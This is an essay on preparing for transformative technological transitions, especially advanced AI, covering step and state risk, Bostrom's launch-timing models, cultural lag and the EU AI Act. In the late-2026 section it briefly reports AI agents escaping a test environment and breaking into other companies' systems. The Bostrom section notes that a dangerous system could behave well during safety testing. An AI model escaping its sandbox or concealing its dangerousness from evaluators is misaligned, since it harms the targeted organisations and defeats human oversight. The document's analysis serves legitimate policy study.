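# Foresight and Institutional Planning for Transformative Technological Transitions

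## What a transformative transition is, and what it means to prepare for one

A transformative transition is a change to a society whose technology, economy and institutions differ from today's about as much as industrial society differs from farming society. The two usual precedents are the adoption of farming and industrialisation. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently, the earliest more than ten thousand years ago, and over the following millennia most of humanity stopped living by foraging. This change brought permanent villages and stored grain, and later cities, taxes and writing. Industrialisation began in Britain in the eighteenth century, when coal and machinery started to do work that people and animals had done. In the countries that followed, the share of people working the land fell from a majority to a few per cent, while wage labour, mass schooling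 and the welfare state spread.

Ordinary innovation changes how people do something but leaves most of the surrounding institutions intact. The shipping container made moving goods far cheaper and put many dockers out of work, yet the courts, insurers and unemployment offices that handled the consequences changed little. In a transformative transition, the institutions that would normally handle the consequences are themselves out of date. English parishes had supported their own poor since Elizabethan times on the assumption that most people stayed near their birthplace, which was no longer true in mill towns full of newcomers.

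Applying the definition takes judgement, because "about as much as" is imprecise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists some of what the century from 1925 to 2025 brought: the structure of DNA, penicillin, the atomic bomb, the internet and decolonisation. An American who lived through all of it began and ended in an industrial society, so for her it was a century of heavy but ordinary innovation, whereas a South Korean of the same age saw her country change from a farming society to an industrial one. A transition can be slow and still qualify, as the spread of farming did over millennia, but its speed determines how long people have to prepare.

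Much recent writing treats advanced AI as the likely cause of the next such transition, because it might greatly speed up research. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. On the trends of early 2025, the cost of running a model at a given level of ability fell about tenfold a year while the hardware for running models grew about 2.5-fold, so the effective number of AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year. If AI effort drew level with human effort, the combined total would be about thirteen times as large one year later. If AI systems do the AI research itself, their capability could then rise rapidly, which is called an intelligence explosion. The argument depends on the trends holding until AI effort matches human effort,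 and extra effort does not speed up every field equally. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to run well ahead of drug development, where experiments are slow and expensive.

### The destination, the odds and the losses

People who argue about whether such a transition is desirable are often answering different questions. Some ask whether the end state, the condition society settles into after the transition, is good, regardless of how society got there. Others ask how likely society is to reach that state, or how much people would lose on the way even if everything ends well.

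Industrialisation shows why we should judge a transition's end state separately from its effects on the people who live through it and from how safe it was. Few people alive today would trade places with an English labourer of 1750, which counts in favour of the end state. But the later gains did not help the hand-loom weavers whom the power loom ruined in the 1820s. They are also poor evidence that the transition was safe, because only a society that survived can look back on it.

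A further question is whether anyone can change the likelihood of arrival. If step risk (the risk of making the change, as opposed to the state risk that builds up while a society stays as it is) were fixed, preparation could only soften the losses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that he never accepted the image of AI development as a throw of dice with a set probability of disaster. He writes that the danger depends on how developers train and test their systems and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. Preparation meant to improve the odds makes sense only if he is at least partly right.

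Humanity could also survive the transition without reaching a good end state. For example, a society could keep its AI under control but leave that control in the hands of one faction, or settle the rights of digital minds badly. MacAskill and Moorhouse object to an "all or nothing" view that they find common among people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. On that view, either AI escapes human control and humanity loses its say for good, or AI stays under control and solves every other problem. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* in its catalogue, *Our research*. The series is about how to improve the futures in which humanity survives.

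### Disruption, catastrophe and lock-in

Some harms of a transition are easier to repair than others. Social disruption is the loss of livelihoods, order, trust or working institutions during a transition, short of permanent catastrophe. Job loss is a clear example. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist known for doubting that AI will raise productivity much, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that 10 per cent job displacement within the next decade is likely. Many displaced workers would find other jobs, and a government could support them in the meantime, but some would never regain their former income or standing.

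A catastrophe is a loss so large that society does not recover from it, or not for many generations. A full-scale nuclear war is the standard example. Writers on AI often use the word more loosely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of "catastrophic damage" from a swarm of misbehaving AI agents. His near-term example is a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Under the stricter definition, that would be a severe disruption, because people could clean the machines and rebuild. However, Amodei expects the possible damage to grow as AI improves.

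Lock-in occurs when a decision or arrangement becomes very hard to reverse, and it can happen without visible damage. James Tillman, whose work appears in Forethought's catalogue, gives the example of the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. The companies treat these rules as provisional, but training data, company routines, users' habits and public expectations could carry them over into far more capable models, for which nobody would have chosen them.

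Some cases are hard to classify. In another paper that Forethought lists, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a coup in which a small group replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the group's leaders. Such a coup might kill nobody, and the economy might even grow. But the regime might last indefinitely, because it would no longer need people who could end it by refusing to obey. The mechanism is lock-in, and anyone who values self-government has reason to call the result a catastrophe.

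### Three kinds of preparation

Preparation is work people do before a transition, or early in it, to improve later decisions or reduce later harms. Its three kinds are easiest to tell apart by what they produce.

Conceptual preparation produces concepts and norms: the categories, questions, standards and options that people work out before they need them to make decisions. Foresight produces forecasts, scenarios and rehearsals. A forecast is a claim about what will happen by when, ideally with a probability. A scenario is a possible future that planners describe in order to test a plan, without claiming that it is the likely one. A tabletop exercise is a rehearsal in which people play decision-makers facing a scenario. Institutional planning produces powers, budgets and procedures, so that somebody has the authority, the money and an agreed process to act when the time comes.

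If a town's bus company plans to replace its 300 drivers with driverless buses, the council has conceptual questions to work through before any bus arrives. It needs to consider who is at fault when a driverless bus injures a cyclist, and whether a driver who now watches six buses on a screen still holds the job her contract describes. Councillors and the union can discuss these questions without hurry beforehand. Otherwise, they may have to do so in the week after an accident.

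To practise foresight, the council might ask an analyst for a forecast, such as a 60 per cent chance that half the bus routes will run without drivers within four years. It might also write a scenario in which the software supplier goes bankrupt just after the last drivers have left. In a tabletop exercise, council officers, the police and the bus company could spend a morning rehearsing their response to the first death involving a driverless bus.

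Institutional planning would mean giving a named officer the legal power to stop the whole fleet within the hour, and putting money into a retraining fund. It could also include an if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a specified action if events cross a specified threshold. For example, the company might promise to put drivers back on any route that has two serious accidents in a month.

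None of these preparations works well alone. The fund cannot pay anyone until somebody has decided whether part-time drivers and mechanics count as displaced. The exercise may show that nobody can legally stop the buses on a Sunday, and only a new rule can fix that. The analyst's estimate of 60 per cent is of little use under deep uncertainty, when the parties cannot agree on probabilities, on the model of the system or on how to value the outcomes. The council then needs a plan that holds up in several different scenarios. Acting early is also risky, because if the council writes a rule before it understands the buses, it can make a mistake that is hard to undo.

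### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI developers now say openly that AI is speeding up AI research. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its own successors. The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose researchers spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, which is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Human researchers still direct the work and use AI largely as an assistant. The estimate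 is less firm than that interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Forecasters disagree widely about dates. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, while others still expect human-level AI to take decades.

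Staff and executives at these companies have asked for more time. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for help in building the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signers wanted "the option to buy time" rather than an immediate slowdown (letter reprinted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They asked the US government to support an international effort because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that developers might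 have to pace AI so that society had time "to harden" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September, Amodei asked for an actual slowdown, though not for companies to stop training models. He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Altman agreed with him, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump did not.

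Extra time has value only if people have something to do with it. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because people could have learned little about the dangers from the weak models of that year. The steps taken since his own request have so far been mostly procedural. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although he recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei said had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. OpenAI's proposal of the same day is at an earlier, more conceptual stage. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, calls for limits on how capable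 superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman described this as a high-level idea, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and said society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

The length of the delay is in dispute. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that researchers are a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. He thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an early pause in AI research and then a serious attempt at an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI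 first. Avi Parrack, writing for Forethought, thinks the United States could probably accept the risk of slowing down, since its main advantage is about nine times China's computing power for AI, not a few months' head start. He worries about a slowdown that coincides with another failure, such as the collapse of export controls on chips.

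## Why the passage can be dangerous when the destination is good

Whether delay makes a transition safer depends on the kind of risk involved. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on advanced AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risk, which builds up while a condition lasts, from step risk, which comes from changing it. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates state risk with asteroids. As long as nobody can deflect them, a collision is more likely by 2030 than by 2029, which is a reason to end the exposure soon. Step risk does not usually depend on how long the change takes, so it gives no such general reason to hurry or to wait.

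Many situations contain both state risk and step risk. A village below an ageing dam faces a state risk every winter. Replacing the dam adds a step risk, because the building work could make the old dam collapse. If engineers survey the old dam first, the work becomes safer, but the village spends another winter below it.

In chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk". Andy Fitch, who interviewed Ord about the book, summed up the practical difference by saying that society needs to address state risks as fast as possible and manage transition risks as sustainably as possible.

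The distinction supports an argument for preparation:

1. The end state may be safe and good.
2. To reach it, society must take a step that can fail.
3. The chance of failure depends on how people take the step, including what they have prepared.
4. So preparation has value even for people who welcome the end state.

Optimists can accept this too. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure most diseases would lose more from a failed step than someone who expects little from it, and so has more reason to prepare. The argument depends mostly on the claim that preparation changes the chance of failure, which is plainly true for the dam but harder to show for a step nobody has taken before. As Ord told Fitch, people usually learn by trial and error, but an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity's long-term potential) leaves no chance to do better next time. People also can't run a thousand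 trials to find out whether the risk is 1 per cent. They have to estimate the danger, and how much their preparation reduces it, from indirect evidence.

### How long to wait

A small model shows how much waiting is worth. Suppose a society faces a state risk of r per year until it takes the step. Its chance of lasting T years is then e^(−rT). Suppose also that the step risk is s0 today and that preparation lowers it at a steady proportional rate k, so that after T years it has fallen to s = s0·e^(−kT). The society has to get through both the wait and the step, so its chance of survival is:

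e^(−rT) · (1 − s0·e^(−kT))

Waiting slightly longer lowers this chance at the proportional rate r, because of the state risk, and raises it at the rate k·s/(1 − s), because the step becomes safer. The best moment to go ahead comes when the two are equal:

s/(1 − s) = r/k

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a 2021 model by Binder with the same kind of optimum, in which society should stop waiting once safety improves no faster than background danger accumulates.

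The following figures are illustrative, not estimates of real risk. The step risk starts at 20 per cent and the state risk is 1 per cent a year, so a society that does not wait has an 80 per cent chance of survival.

| Rate at which preparation lowers step risk (k) | Best wait | Step risk at that point | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | none | 20% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 3.6 years | 16.7% | 80.3% |
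| 0.1 | 7.9 years | 9.1% | 84.0% |
| 0.2 | 7.2 years | 4.8% | 88.6% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 years | 2.0% | 93.6% |

Doubling k from 0.1 to 0.2 raises survival by more than four percentage points and slightly shortens the best wait. In this example, better preparation is therefore worth more than a longer delay. If k is below 0.04, the society gains nothing by waiting, because the state risk accumulates faster than the step becomes safer. Waiting too long can also be worse than not waiting. With k at 0.1, a society that waits thirty years makes the step almost safe but has only a 73 per cent chance of surviving both the wait and the step.

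The model treats k as fixed, but in practice it depends on whether anyone uses the wait to prepare, and it is zero if no one does. The state risk can also change during the wait, for example if weaker but still dangerous versions of the new technology spread.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom applies this reasoning to superintelligence and reaches conclusions that surprised many who knew his earlier work. He compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a person who declines to play roulette is safe. Without the operation, the patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. The operation could kill him at once or give him many healthy years. The patient represents humanity, and the disease represents ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die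 every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could develop medicine that prevents most of those deaths.

He adopts a person-affecting standpoint, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. Deaths from old age during a delay therefore count as a harm of the delay, while the loss of all future generations is given no weight.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching increases average remaining life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on the assumed gain in lifespan. If success raised the average only from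 40 years to 60, the risk would have to be below one in three.

In the fuller models, society chooses a launch date, and safety work lowers the risk in the meantime. Bostrom finds that the best delay is then usually a single-digit number of years. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety work progresses at a middling pace, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress means that waiting achieves little. In these models, discounting the future by 3 per cent a year favours a later launch, because the extra centuries of life count for less. So does assuming that people value an additional year less when they already expect to live for centuries. A much better quality of life after the launch favours an earlier one.

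Another of the models divides the wait into the time before general AI is technically ready and a deliberate pause between readiness and full deployment. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after the system is ready, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. He assumes some weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. In some cases, the best strategy in the model is to speed up the earlier phase to reach this productive period sooner.

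Bostrom also thinks that the time before readiness is harder to change. One reason, shown by a formula in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), is that when resources grow exponentially, reducing the share that goes to research delays a milestone by less than one might expect. Suppose resources double every year, progress is proportional to research input and a milestone is five years away. Halving the research share delays the milestone by only about one year, because a year's growth makes up for the cut.

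When researchers do not know how risky a system is, Bostrom recommends basing the launch date on safety test results instead of fixing it in advance. Developers would launch sooner if the system kept passing and later if it kept failing. The tests in his model can identify a terrible system but can barely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They would be even less useful if a dangerous system could behave well during testing. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström raises this possibility in criticising Amodei and points to growing evidence that current systems are starting to show the situational awareness needed for such concealment.

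Bostrom warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and he does not present the models as a case for any particular policy. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving while AI development stood still, restarting could bring a sudden and more dangerous jump in capability. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He is most sympathetic to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, since the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he notes that such leads are currently a few months long.

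### Whose survival counts

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom as a major influence, objects more to the paper's standpoint than to its calculations. He cares about future generations, and Bostrom's model gives that preference no weight. He guesses that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but the guess shows how much the model depends on assuming that people want to maximise their own years of healthy life. He also objects that the paper doesn't mention consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, and Häggström thinks AI developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they take a comparable risk on its behalf. He also worries that policymakers will take the paper literally, while Bostrom can always reply that he was only working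 out what one moral view implies.

Bostrom gave roughly that reply in the online discussion of the paper. He said that he does not endorse the person-affecting standpoint all things considered, and that analysing one view at a time is a normal way to study a complicated moral question. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, since they spend far more on amenities for the living than on problems such as nuclear waste. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. This seems right, and it matters for the result because the model's recommended launch date would be the same even if everyone alive were certain to be the last generation.

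Other readers found problems within the person-affecting standpoint. Bostrom lets x stand for the expected share of the population that dies as well as the chance that everyone dies. One reader pointed out that the simple model would therefore count a launch as an improvement even if it killed 97 per cent of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, compared with 40 without the launch. Several readers complained that the paper barely considers other ways to extend life. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He writes in the paper that if medicine were about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent, a 50-year wait would carry a lower risk of dying than a ten-year wait does now.

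Under the survival formula, the best time to take the step depends heavily on whether future generations count. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a yearly risk of death of about 2.5 per cent. If the step risk is 20 per cent and k is 0.1, a person who cares only about reaching the other side alive should want the step taken immediately. For humanity as a whole, the state risk includes only dangers that could end humanity or permanently damage its prospects, because new generations replace people who die of other causes. If those dangers amount to 0.1 per cent a year, the same starting step risk and k give a best wait of about thirty years, by which time the step risk has fallen to about 1 per cent.

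This difference helps explain why Bostrom's earlier writing supports the opposite view. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes on his book, he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk, and so thought rapid progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable. A 2003 paper of his showed that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes humanity's survival more likely.

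Decision-makers may be considering a different risk from either of these. With k at 0.1, a government that sees a 1 per cent yearly chance of its own destruction would go ahead once the step risk had fallen to 9 per cent, but humanity would do better to wait until the risk was close to 1 per cent.

### When the danger outlasts the step

Nuclear weapons are a hard case for the distinction because they involve both kinds of risk. Building the first one involved a step risk. Before the test of July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded it could not. That danger passed within moments of the detonation. The larger danger comes from living in a world with nuclear arsenals, and it has been accumulating since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance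 of at least one war in 80 years would be 55 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be about 8 per cent.

The physicists' preparation did not address this second danger, because they checked the explosion, not the rivalry that would follow. Reducing that danger has taken treaties, hotlines and safer ways of controlling the weapons. People preparing for a transition therefore have to examine the state it leads to as carefully as the transition itself.

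Nuclear weapons are a human-made danger but mainly a state risk, which also weakens an inference in the EA Forum's reference entry on the two kinds of risk. The entry associates natural dangers with state risk and human-made dangers with step risk. Since human-made dangers make up most of existential risk, it concludes that most existential risk comes from moving to new states.

The whole nuclear age could be one step in a longer passage. Ord pictures humanity walking along a narrow ledge, and in his conversation with Fitch he names nuclear weapons as the first risk humanity imposed on itself. The ledge leads to what he calls "existential security", a condition in which humanity has dealt with the present dangers and has lasting safeguards against new ones. On this view the danger is temporary if such a condition exists and humanity can reach it.

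The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far. If it stays high, getting through this century safely is worth much less than people who expect a vast future assume. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive about four more centuries. Halving the risk for this century alone adds only half a century, because the risk returns to 20 per cent in the next. If the risk instead fell to 0.1 per cent in every later century, halving this century's risk would add about a hundred centuries.

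Supporters of the step view reply that humanity needs only some real chance of becoming very safe, even if that outcome is unlikely. In the example, even a one-in-ten chance that risk falls so sharply makes the expected gain about ten centuries, twenty times what it would be if the risk never fell. The arithmetic is valid, but the case then depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate. The reply also considers only two outcomes, when risk might settle at an intermediate level, such as the 1 per cent a century that would still leave a long future. Even if Thorstad's doubt is justified, there is still an ordinary reason to prepare, because halving a 20 per cent risk gives the people of this century a much better chance of living out their lives, whatever happens to the risk afterwards.

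### Faster growth and total risk

If the present state is already dangerous, standing still is not safe either. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) use a mathematical model to examine whether faster technological progress would then raise or lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Citing Thorstad, they agree that people have defended the idea of a uniquely dangerous period "surprisingly little", but they think there are good reasons to believe it.

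If the annual rate of existential risk, added up over all future time, is X, the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). If that rate depends only on how advanced technology is, faster progress reduces the total risk because society spends less time at each dangerous level. For example, if crossing a dangerous range of technology takes 100 years at a risk of 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of getting through is about 61 per cent. At double the speed, it takes 50 years and the chance is about 78 per cent. If technology stops advancing for good while some risk remains, the chance of surviving forever is zero. Acceleration may still raise the risk in the near term, so people who care mainly about the next few years can have a reason to slow down even when speed improves humanity's long-run chances.

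Wealth adds a second effect. A richer society gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it is willing to give up more for safety. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, found that risk could therefore rise and later fall as an economy grows, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that growth may raise the yearly danger yet leave society with fewer dangerous years in total. In the December 2025 version of their joint paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

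This conclusion depends on policy responding well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which safety policy improves on a fixed timetable, however fast technology advances. Slow progress then keeps the cumulative risk finite, while sufficiently fast progress makes it infinite and reduces the chance of permanent survival to zero. In the more favourable version, a single planner chooses the best policy for society. Competing companies and governments may not choose that policy, since each gains from moving ahead while others bear much of the danger. Growiec (2025) examines growth and existential risk under transformative AI in *The Economics of p(doom)* and calls for stronger safeguards against irreversible harm.

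The result also changes when the danger comes from making discoveries rather than from living with the resulting technologies, as it might for a virology laboratory or an AI whose first effects nobody can predict. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, speed may then have no direct effect on total risk, because each discovery carries the same risk whether it comes early or late. But speed raises the total risk if running several dangerous experiments at once is riskier than running them in sequence, unless the prospect of faster growth leads society to spend enough extra on safety to compensate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore call the effect of acceleration on transition risk ambiguous.

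The 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper concerns "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which progress speeds up equally across fields. If AI research sped up while safety work and lawmaking continued at their old pace, the situation would be closer to the fixed-timetable example, in which faster progress can be disastrous.

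## When technology changes faster than institutions can

The idea that harm arises when parts of a society change at different speeds, as when AI research speeds up and lawmaking does not, is about a century old. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that the parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different rates. Material things such as machines and buildings usually change first. The laws, customs and organisations through which people live with those things, which he called the "adaptive culture", change later. He called this delay "cultural lag" and blamed it for many of the social problems of his time.

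He tested the idea most fully on injuries at work. When people worked with hand tools, an injured American worker had to sue for negligence to get compensation, and this worked tolerably because accidents were few. Then factories and railways made accidents common, while the courts made employers harder to sue. Judges held that a worker accepted the ordinary risks of a job by taking it, and that the employer owed nothing if the worker or any fellow worker had been careless. A brakeman crushed because a signalman had fallen asleep could therefore get nothing from the railway.

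Workers' compensation laws replaced these lawsuits with almost automatic payments. Ogburn judged that the United States had needed such laws since some time between 1850 and 1870. No state had a general one in force before 1910, and nearly all the heavily industrial states had one by the end of 1915, so he put the lag at about half a century. To gauge the harm, he applied the accident rates of the 1910s to the workforce of earlier decades and estimated 300,000 deaths and nine million long disabilities between 1870 and 1910. Compensation laws could have prevented only some of these, by giving employers a reason to make work safer sooner, but they would have done more to help the injured and their families. In one New York study of 902 accidents, 44 per cent of the victims received nothing.

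Ogburn's critics thought he gave technology too large a role. LibreTexts' *Ogburn's Theory* defines hard technological determinism as the view that technology governs how society is organised. Soft determinism also holds that technology drives change, but leaves people some choice about the results. In a 1924 review, *Social Change*, the psychologist Floyd Allport praised Ogburn's treatment of lag but faulted him for writing about culture as if it existed apart from what people do. Ogburn did not think technology always leads. The encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* notes that he gave early Buddhist India as a case where religion changed first and other parts of society followed.

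His own evidence on compensation supports the softer view. Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s, and Britain and France in the 1890s. American factories used much the same machines, but American workers waited about twenty or thirty years longer, partly because courts struck down early laws in Maryland, Montana and New York. The machines created the need for new rules, but politics and constitutional law determined how long workers went without them, and people can shorten delays that have political causes.

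A lag is also hard to measure. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of why the concept stayed popular so long, records that critics attacked the idea as subjective. Ogburn could date the new laws to within a few years, but when the old ones became inadequate depends on what one thinks employers owed their workers, and a mill owner in 1870 might have denied that there was any lag.

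Ogburn allowed that people might avoid a lag altogether by working out new rules before the technology changed and applying them at about the same time as the change. He thought this would take a very high degree of planning, prediction and control, and he expected that in a very large number of cases the technology would change before the rules did.

### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue from the premise that technology can change faster than institutions, and they give a reason to expect the gap to widen. They expect that once AI contributes as much research effort as humans do, the world's total research effort will grow almost as fast as AI effort does. On the trends of early 2025, that would be close to 25-fold a year.

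Progress grows more slowly than research effort because discoveries get harder as the easy ones are used up, and because people working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years, slightly less than doubling every year, to produce a century's worth of progress. In a deliberately cautious case, they assume that AI matches human researchers only after training runs have stopped growing. They also assume that AI does not set off a self-sustaining acceleration in its own software, although they give such an acceleration a roughly even chance. Research effort still grows fivefold a year in this case, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

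To allow for slow experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold and still conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Their growth figures are well over a year old, but the conclusion does not depend on their accuracy. A 10,000-fold rise over ten years requires growth of only about 2.5-fold a year, a tenth of the 25-fold trend.

The conclusion depends more on whether AI will match human researchers across most kinds of research, and on the allowance for experiments, which is a guess. METR's later assessment of Anthropic covers only AI research, so it doesn't settle either point. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that rapid progress in some fields can make up for slow progress in others. That is true on average, but a decade with a century's progress in mathematics and software and ten years' progress in medicine would look little like the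 century since 1925.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates rapid technological change by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. The first people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Governments set up the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union in less than eight months. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

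If everything really ran ten times as fast, including thought, sleep, travel and elections, this compression would harm nobody. Kennedy could fit more than three hours' worth of ordinary deliberation into his 20 minutes. The same events would happen in the same order, and only a clock outside the process would show a difference. The harm depends on how fast technology moves relative to people, so speeding up technology tenfold while people stay as they are is equivalent to leaving technology alone and slowing people down tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore give a second version of the story, in which the century's technology arrives on its real dates but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

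Having less time can also change what people decide. Many of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes on the missile sites, but several days of argument moved the group towards a naval blockade. His brother Robert, who took part, later wrote that they would have chosen a much riskier course if forced to decide within a day.

Institutions can fall behind new technology even when they work as well as they ever did. Suppose technology raises ten questions a year that need a law or a court ruling, and a country's institutions can settle twelve. If both numbers rise tenfold, the institutions still keep up. If only the number of questions rises, to 100, they fall behind by 88 a year and are 880 behind after a decade. This example treats all questions as equally important. In practice, officials would choose those that looked urgent, and the danger would come from questions whose importance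 nobody noticed until the answer had become hard to change.

### Forty months for a European law

The European Union's AI Act is a current example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it entered into force in August 2024. It requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses who should get credit, to manage risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, 40 months after the Act entered into force, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

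AI systems can change a great deal in that time. A common measure of their progress is the length of task they can usually complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the doubling time at roughly seven months for machine learning tasks. Some estimates from 2026 are closer to four months. If either trend held for the whole period, task length would grow as follows.

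| Doubling time | Doublings in 40 months | Growth in task length | What a limit of one hour would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.7 | about 52-fold | a little over a working week |
| 4 months | 10 | 1,024-fold | about six months of full-time work |

Forty months is quick compared with Ogburn's example. But on his figures, the number of American men in industrial jobs took about twenty years to double in the late nineteenth century, so the workforce at risk doubled only two or three times during the half-century lag in compensation. The number of workers at risk and task length are very different quantities, so the comparison shows only that the length of a lag in years means little unless we also know how fast conditions are changing.

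The effect of the delay also depends on how lawmakers write the rules. The high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act apply to uses of AI, so a duty to keep a person in charge of hiring software makes sense whether the software can work alone for an hour or a month, although checking its work may become much harder. Rules that name a technical quantity tend to become outdated faster. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can change that number without a new law. Lawmakers had to add the chapter on such models during the negotiations because the 2021 proposal dealt mainly with systems built for a particular purpose. During the 40 months, existing European rules on data protection and discrimination still cover much of what hiring software does.

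### When slow adoption protects people

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think comparisons like this one track the wrong kind of progress. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that the pace of social change depends much more on adoption, which takes decades, than on invention. They distinguish inventing new methods from developing useful products, and both from the spread of those products through people's habits, firms and laws. Slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. Language models are the method and an AI code editor is the product. Some people already use such products to make simple apps, and a later stage might be software tailored to each user.

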